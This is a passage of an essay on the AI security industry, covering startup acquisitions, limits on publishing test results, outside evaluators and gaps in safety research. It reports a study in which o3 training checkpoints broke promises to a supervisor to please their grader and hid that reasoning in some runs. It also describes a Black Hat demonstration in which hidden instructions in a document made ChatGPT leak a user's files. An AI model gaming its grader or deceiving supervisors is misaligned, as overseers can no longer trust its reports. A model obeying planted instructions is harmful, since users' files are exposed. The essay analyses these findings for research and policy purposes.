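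Robust Intelligence's researchers kept publishing after Cisco bought the startup. In January 2025, a few months after the purchase, they and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them. That April, a Cisco team led by the startup's co-founder Yaron Singer released a language model for security work that anyone could download. Invariant's researchers also kept publishing at Snyk. In February 2026 they reported that about 13% of the nearly 4,000 downloadable agent skills they had scanned had at least one critical security problem.

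These examples suggest that purchases don't simply silence researchers. The findings also helped sell the owners' products, which include Cisco's filters for unsafe models and Snyk's scanner for unsafe skills. Researchers at an independent startup also have an incentive to publish findings that help sell its products. But a large vendor has more partners and customers to offend, and the public can't see when it decides not to publish something.

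It is too early to judge two other teams because neither CrowdStrike's purchase of Dreadnode nor F5's purchase of Zenity had closed by early December 2026. Both teams were still independent when they did the work described here. Dreadnode published a benchmark in 2025 that measured how well language models could attack other AI systems by themselves. Otto reports that Zenity Labs has more than 30 researchers and helps lead work on a widely used list of the ten main security risks for agents. Its researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that a document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak files from a user's online storage.

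### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Outsiders can test a free tool whenever they like, but the contract for a commercial product may forbid customers from publishing test results. VirusTotal similarly forbids using its site to compare antivirus products. Software companies have used such terms since the 1980s. They mainly argue that a tester who sets up a product badly can mislead thousands of buyers.

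Network Associates, which bought PGP, used one of these clauses to bar customers from publishing reviews without its consent. In 1999 it objected when a trade magazine reviewed its Gauntlet firewall without permission. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court stopped the company from using the clause. The ruling did not end the practice elsewhere.

In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had broken its contract, obtained the software improperly and carried out an incomplete test. The judge refused, and NSS published a report, advising buyers to be cautious.

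NSS withdrew the report when the two companies settled in 2019, admitting that the results were inaccurate and that it had tested Falcon without properly switching on the features that block attacks. CrowdStrike's complaint about the method therefore had merit. But customers can only discover a bad test if they can see it, and nobody outside the two companies could have examined the evidence if CrowdStrike had won in 2017.

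NSS had also sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the testing group AMTSO in 2018, accusing them of agreeing to avoid testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. That case ended without a trial. NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. A tester that depends on selling reports has little money to sue companies many times its size.

### Vendors that leave a public test

Vendors can also choose not to take part in public tests. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, imitates the methods of a known group of attackers and publishes which steps each product detected. Nineteen vendors took part in its 2024 evaluation of business security products. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, which had 11 participants.

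All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its programme for making its own products more secure. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks said their engineers could do more for customers by working on their platforms. This is plausible, because preparing for the evaluation can occupy a team for months. The vendors had also advertised excellent results from 2024, so there is no sign that they were avoiding the evaluation because of poor past results. But a bad score could have hurt them more than another good one would have helped.

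Besides removing three sets of results, the withdrawals could make the remaining scores misleading. Suppose 20 vendors would detect between 50% and 100% of the steps in a new test, and the 10 weakest stay out. The published scores might then run from 75% to 100%, and a buyer could think that the whole market had improved. MITRE's evaluation did not cover prompt filters or other AI guardrails, so the withdrawals did not directly affect evidence about them. But two of the three vendors had just bought AI security startups, and no public test of similar standing existed for the products they acquired.

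### Access for outside evaluators of AI models

Some AI developers let outsiders examine models before release. These outsiders look for dangers that guardrail vendors seldom study, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to carry out long tasks without supervision.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems perform such tasks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. That is far more than a customer gets, and it helped METR judge whether the model might be hiding its abilities. But METR had to take the answers on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this approval requirement and said it had not accepted one for its other published reports.

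METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Not being paid makes it more independent than a tester that the developer hires or owns. But it needs the developer's cooperation for future evaluations, which could make any evaluator hesitate to publish harsh criticism.

In 2025 OpenAI gave the government-funded UK AI Security Institute confidential information about the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, as well as versions of the models with some safeguards removed. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen the safeguards. The public saw only a summary because publishing every detail would have helped attackers, so readers have to trust both organisations about how serious the weaknesses were and how well the fixes worked.

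This access was voluntary and reached only a few organisations. Researchers without an agreement were bound by the developers' ordinary terms of use, and a developer could suspend their accounts for the kind of attack red teaming requires. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for suitable evaluators and find none. The second exception makes the supply of independent testers important, because when a specialist team joins a developer, that developer's competitors have one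 fewer team they could appoint.

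## 2024 to 2026: safety problems that no suite sells a product for

Independent testers of AI models mostly look for dangers that security vendors don't list among their products' features. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses eight risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. More than 100 experts guided the work, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The table lists each risk and what the suites offer against it.

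| Risk | What suites offer | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | Some blocking of scams and malicious links that reach a customer | Fraud and fake intimate images aimed at everyone else |
| Influence and manipulation | Rules about what a customer's own chatbot may say | Persuasion by systems the customer doesn't run |
| Cyberattacks | The vendors' main business | Victims who can't pay for protection |
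| Biological and chemical weapons | Filters on a customer's own AI applications | Models that an attacker runs privately |
| Unreliable systems | Testing, activity records and checks for made-up answers | Errors that harm only outsiders |
| Loss of control | Permission limits and kill switches | Aims that a model picked up in training |
| Effects on jobs | Nothing | The whole problem |
| Effects on people's autonomy | Nothing | Dependence on chatbots and weaker critical thinking |

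None of the eight headings is specifically for data leaks, prompt injection or excessive permissions, the problems vendors cover best. One reason is that Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to risks at the frontier of AI and left out privacy and bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

### From data leaks to drifting agents

Prisma AIRS illustrates what the market covers well. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS*, the suite's firewall looks for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, malicious code or links in a model's output, and attempts to overload a model. Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS safeguards the enterprise AI ecosystem* reports that the suite also finds excessive permissions and unsafe settings. A feature described in Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) maps how a customer's models, datasets and agents depend on one another, so staff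 can estimate how far the damage from a break-in might spread.

Vendors sell products for these problems because the customer bears the loss and software can look for a definite sign, such as a card number in an outgoing message or a permission nobody uses. Many products address these problems without solving them, since persistent attackers still get past most filters.

The suites only partly address agents that drift from their task. They can flag an agent whose behaviour changes or no longer fits its recorded purpose, but only if the problem shows in what the agent does. An agent that does the right thing for a bad reason will have a perfect activity log until that reason leads it to act differently.

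### A model that works for its grader

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers want, nobody can tell whether a model is reward-seeking by watching what it does.

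*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar failures. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from the development of OpenAI's o3, and trained two versions of each on invented documents. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

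| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training in 14 other coding evaluations, though the rise was clearer in some than in others.

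Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers would have taken less work, but models often recognise such a statement as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. On a separate set of tests, two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please them in 39% to 42%, so an observability product that records the model's reasoning would miss some cases.

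The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't show how often the o3 that customers used would break a promise. The invented documents may also have made the models reason more about honesty in general. Both versions of the earlier checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading the documents than the checkpoint had before. But a general effect can't explain why the gap between the two versions grew so much.

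No security product required this study, and a security vendor could not have done it alone, because the study needed checkpoints that only OpenAI had. Outsiders also had no agreed measure of reward-seeking to put in a contract. OpenAI had a commercial reason to take part, since customers won't want an agent that lies about its work. The product is missing more because outsiders lack access and an agreed measure than because no one would benefit from it.

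### Open models, interacting agents and outsiders

The lack of a product that prevents the misuse of open-weight models is simpler to explain, because the people who misuse them would have to be the buyers. A developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer can't recall the model afterwards, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. A vendor can sell a filter to a university that worries about its students' requests, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't install one.

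Before release, the developer could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the trained model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes this method, called unlearning. In one experiment, a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking fell almost to the level of guessing, with little loss elsewhere. But unlearning doesn't make a model more useful to ordinary customers, and the people it might save don't pay the developer. Controls on weapon materials also offer protection, but AI security vendors don't sell them.

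When agents interact, it is often unclear who should pay. Suppose 50 companies each let a trading agent sell up to $2 million of shares without approval. Prices dip, and all 50 agents sell at once, which puts $100 million of shares on the market and turns the dip into a crash. No agent has exceeded its limit, so each company's monitor reports that its agent behaved correctly. Something similar happened with simpler programs in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars.

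Delaney and colleagues think that this confusion over blame weakens two of the usual incentives for safety research, because neither regulators nor the public can easily hold one developer responsible. A third remains, since customers will want agents that cooperate well. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas by importance and by how much progress funding could bring. Work on interactions among agents consistently ranked highly.

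A safety product can itself harm people who aren't its customers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites research which found that filters for toxic language and some safety training harm speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of most users' messages but 5% of the messages from a group that makes up 4% of users. The overall rate is 1.16%, so a company that checks only the average will hardly notice the problem. People in the smaller group can't choose another filter, because the company buys it.

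### What researchers publish

Counts of research papers also show gaps. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by main topic. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. One was about deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it, and none were about multi-agent safety.

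They expected companies to gain little further incentive to work on these last two topics. That forecast was too pessimistic in at least one case, since Højmark and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Delaney and colleagues' count of zero for multi-agent safety was also too low, because their search missed relevant work that Google DeepMind had published, for reasons such as the first author being at another institution.

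*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how much AI research addresses what happens after release. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The researchers also searched the whole sample for keywords about risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots.

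Keyword searches can miss relevant papers. The medical search, for example, looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues classified 16% of the companies' papers as safety or reliability research, compared with 12% of the universities', so the companies were not less interested in safety overall. They concentrated on testing and training models before release.

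Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on access to data. AI companies have records of how millions of people use their products, but publishing them could help someone sue. Outside researchers have reason to study the harm but lack these records. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies give approved researchers limited access, with legal protection for both sides. They also found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Companies buy plenty of filters, so demand for a product does not always lead to published research on the problem it addresses.

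Silva's count, the largest and most recent, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were mainly about the safety of highly capable AI, and they were spread very unevenly across some topics.

| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red teaming | 422 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 398 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
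| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Fewer than 1% used evidence from systems in use.

Some of the gaps are smaller than they appear in these figures. A language model assigned each paper one main topic based on its title and abstract, so a paper that used interpretability to detect deception might count only as interpretability. Silva's definition also classed most work on discrimination as ethics rather than safety, which partly explains why safety papers seldom mentioned people. The figures also cover only conference papers. Researchers may publish elsewhere, and those who study biological weapons have good reasons not to publish everything.

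The number of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, found more than 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, whereas Silva counted 1,282 for that year. Under *Brainrot*'s broader definition, discrimination and hate speech were among the most popular topics. The two counts agree more closely on which topics hardly appear.

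### Who pays for the work

AI developers do much of this research themselves and also pay others to do it. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money came from governments, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total.

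A fund with many contributors depends less on any one of them, but developers still help pay for research that may find fault with their models. Future funding is also uncertain. GovCon Exec reported in February 2026 that a second round would probably open that summer. However, the institute says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

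Two other British programmes pay for work with few commercial buyers. By 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to research on AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. The AI Security Institute has given about £4 million to 20 projects on the effects of AI on healthcare, energy and other essential services, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

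The three programmes total about £90 million, or $121 million at the exchange rate GovCon Exec used. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI alone. The known prices of the AI security startups that vendors bought or agreed to buy between August 2024 and December 2026 total about $4.4 billion. That total includes $300 million for Koi, the price Palo Alto Networks disclosed in a filing, according to Converge Digest's *Palo Alto Networks expands AI security stack*. Earlier press reports put the price at $400 million.

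This comparison is rough because most of a purchase price goes to founders and investors in return for customers, software and expected profits, while a grant pays for future work. The buyer may also pay partly in shares. The British total leaves out other countries, most philanthropic grants and whatever AI developers spend on their own safety teams, which could be the largest amount.

Public funding for safety work that no vendor sells is small compared with the prices paid for startups, but not compared with what one startup can spend on research. Zenity's laboratory has more than 30 researchers. If each costs $250,000 a year, the team costs about $7.5 million a year, and the alignment fund's $36.3 million could support a team of that size for almost five years.

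### Whether consolidation caused the gaps

The timing suggests that vendors' purchases of startups mostly didn't cause the gaps in safety research. Multi-agent safety was already almost absent from Delaney and colleagues' count, which ended in July 2024, a month before Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence. Published safety research then grew quickly while vendors were buying startups, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, by Silva's count. Conference papers can appear long after the work begins, so the latest purchases may not have affected these figures yet.

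For many of the neglected problems, there was also no startup to buy. None of the 25 startups bought since August 2024 worked mainly on reward-seeking or on failures among different companies' agents. The earlier example of a vendor's roadmap helps explain why, since an independent startup sells to the same customers as the vendor that might buy it.

Researchers may have good reasons for publishing few papers on a topic. The *Expert Survey* identified eight areas as very important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million over two years. Such areas may need more money, or researchers may first need a better idea.

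High prices for startups could still draw researchers away from this work. The paper counts can't measure this effect because they don't record what researchers at acquired companies would otherwise have studied.

### Can a company sell safety?

Apollo Research began under a nonprofit sponsor and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI coding agents, while philanthropies continued to support its policy work and some of its research. The study of reward-seeking appeared six months later, so the change did not immediately end Apollo's work on problems that security customers weren't asking about.

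Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for such companies in *The case for AGI safety products*. He argues that some tools can make money today and also reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take an expert at least six months. A monitor that catches ordinary coding agents misbehaving might, with some changes, catch a more capable agent deceiving its developer. Selling the monitor would provide real cases to learn from and money for computing, which Hobbhahn thought could reach $10 million to $100 million for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027.

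The argument depends on how much of what a company learns from today's products will apply to later systems. Hobbhahn accepts this, and doesn't recommend the model for theoretical research or most policy work, where there is no clear business case. He also warns that a company can get "pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety tests to AI developers and then find that the developers will pay more for tests of their models' capabilities.

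The small number of developers adds to this pressure. Suppose five developers would each pay $3 million a year for a test of reward-seeking, while 2,000 ordinary companies would each pay $50,000 a year for a monitor that stops data leaks. The test would bring in $15 million a year and the monitor $100 million. Investors would prefer the monitor, even if the founders cared more about the test.

Critics think the incentives are worse than that. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* argues that the funders nonprofits have to please usually want to improve the world too, whereas customers mainly want to solve their own immediate problems. A commenter replied that many nonprofits achieve little because they rarely find out whether their work helps, while a business soon learns whether anyone will use its product. The answer was that sales only show whether the product helps customers.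 Both points are fair, since a safety test can't make models safer unless developers use it, but they may widely use one that doesn't measure the danger its makers were worried about.

BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* adds that venture investors have far more money than philanthropies and that most AI use happens outside the leading developers, where a startup can put safety features directly into products. It acknowledges that people often worry that such companies abandon their original purpose, and that Anthropic is the strongest example because it began as a safety company and now speeds up the development of advanced AI. The essay argues that there are too few examples to call this a pattern. But with so few examples, it's just as hard to be confident that new companies will avoid the problem. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which encourages investment in safety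 startups, concedes that some of the gravest dangers will need public money and international cooperation.

Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put that mission first. That director may matter most if a large vendor offers to buy Apollo. Agent-monitoring software is the kind of product vendors paid most for in 2026, and a single director could normally object to a sale but not prevent it.

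### Laws, insurance and public money as buyers

Regulation has created demand for safety work before. Interest in unlearning grew partly because European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and retraining a model for each request would be very expensive. Researchers then began applying unlearning to knowledge about biological weapons. The law had given companies a reason to pay for research on a technique that might also reduce a danger the law doesn't address.

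The EU code of practice could do the same for loss-of-control tests, since its safety chapter calls for outside evaluators. Elsewhere, most such testing was still voluntary in early 2026. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before starting a nonprofit to promote independent audits, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that developers "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

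A law also has to require the right kind of access. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its work on o3 supports the argument, since the team saw the change in the model's behaviour clearly only when it compared checkpoints.

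An insurer that would have to pay for damage can create buyers for safety tests by charging less to customers who pass them. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, develops safety standards and insurance for AI systems. But insurers have little reason to prevent harm for which no customer is liable, and they can't pay out more than they have. If an insurer with $2 billion faces a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, it would pay at most $20 million a year on average, although the expected damage is $1 billion a year. It would therefore spend far too little on prevention, even if the law made its customers liable for everything.

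Governments can fund the work directly, as Britain does with its grants. The UK government says its alignment programme was also designed to attract private investment in alignment startups. These startups might raise money more easily if public bodies promised to buy a successful product.

Public buyers could also set safety conditions for the AI systems they already buy. A health service, for instance, could require a test for reward-seeking before it bought an agent to manage patients' records. The supplier would have to let the testers retrain copies of its model, as OpenAI did for Apollo, and few public bodies are large enough customers to insist on that by themselves.
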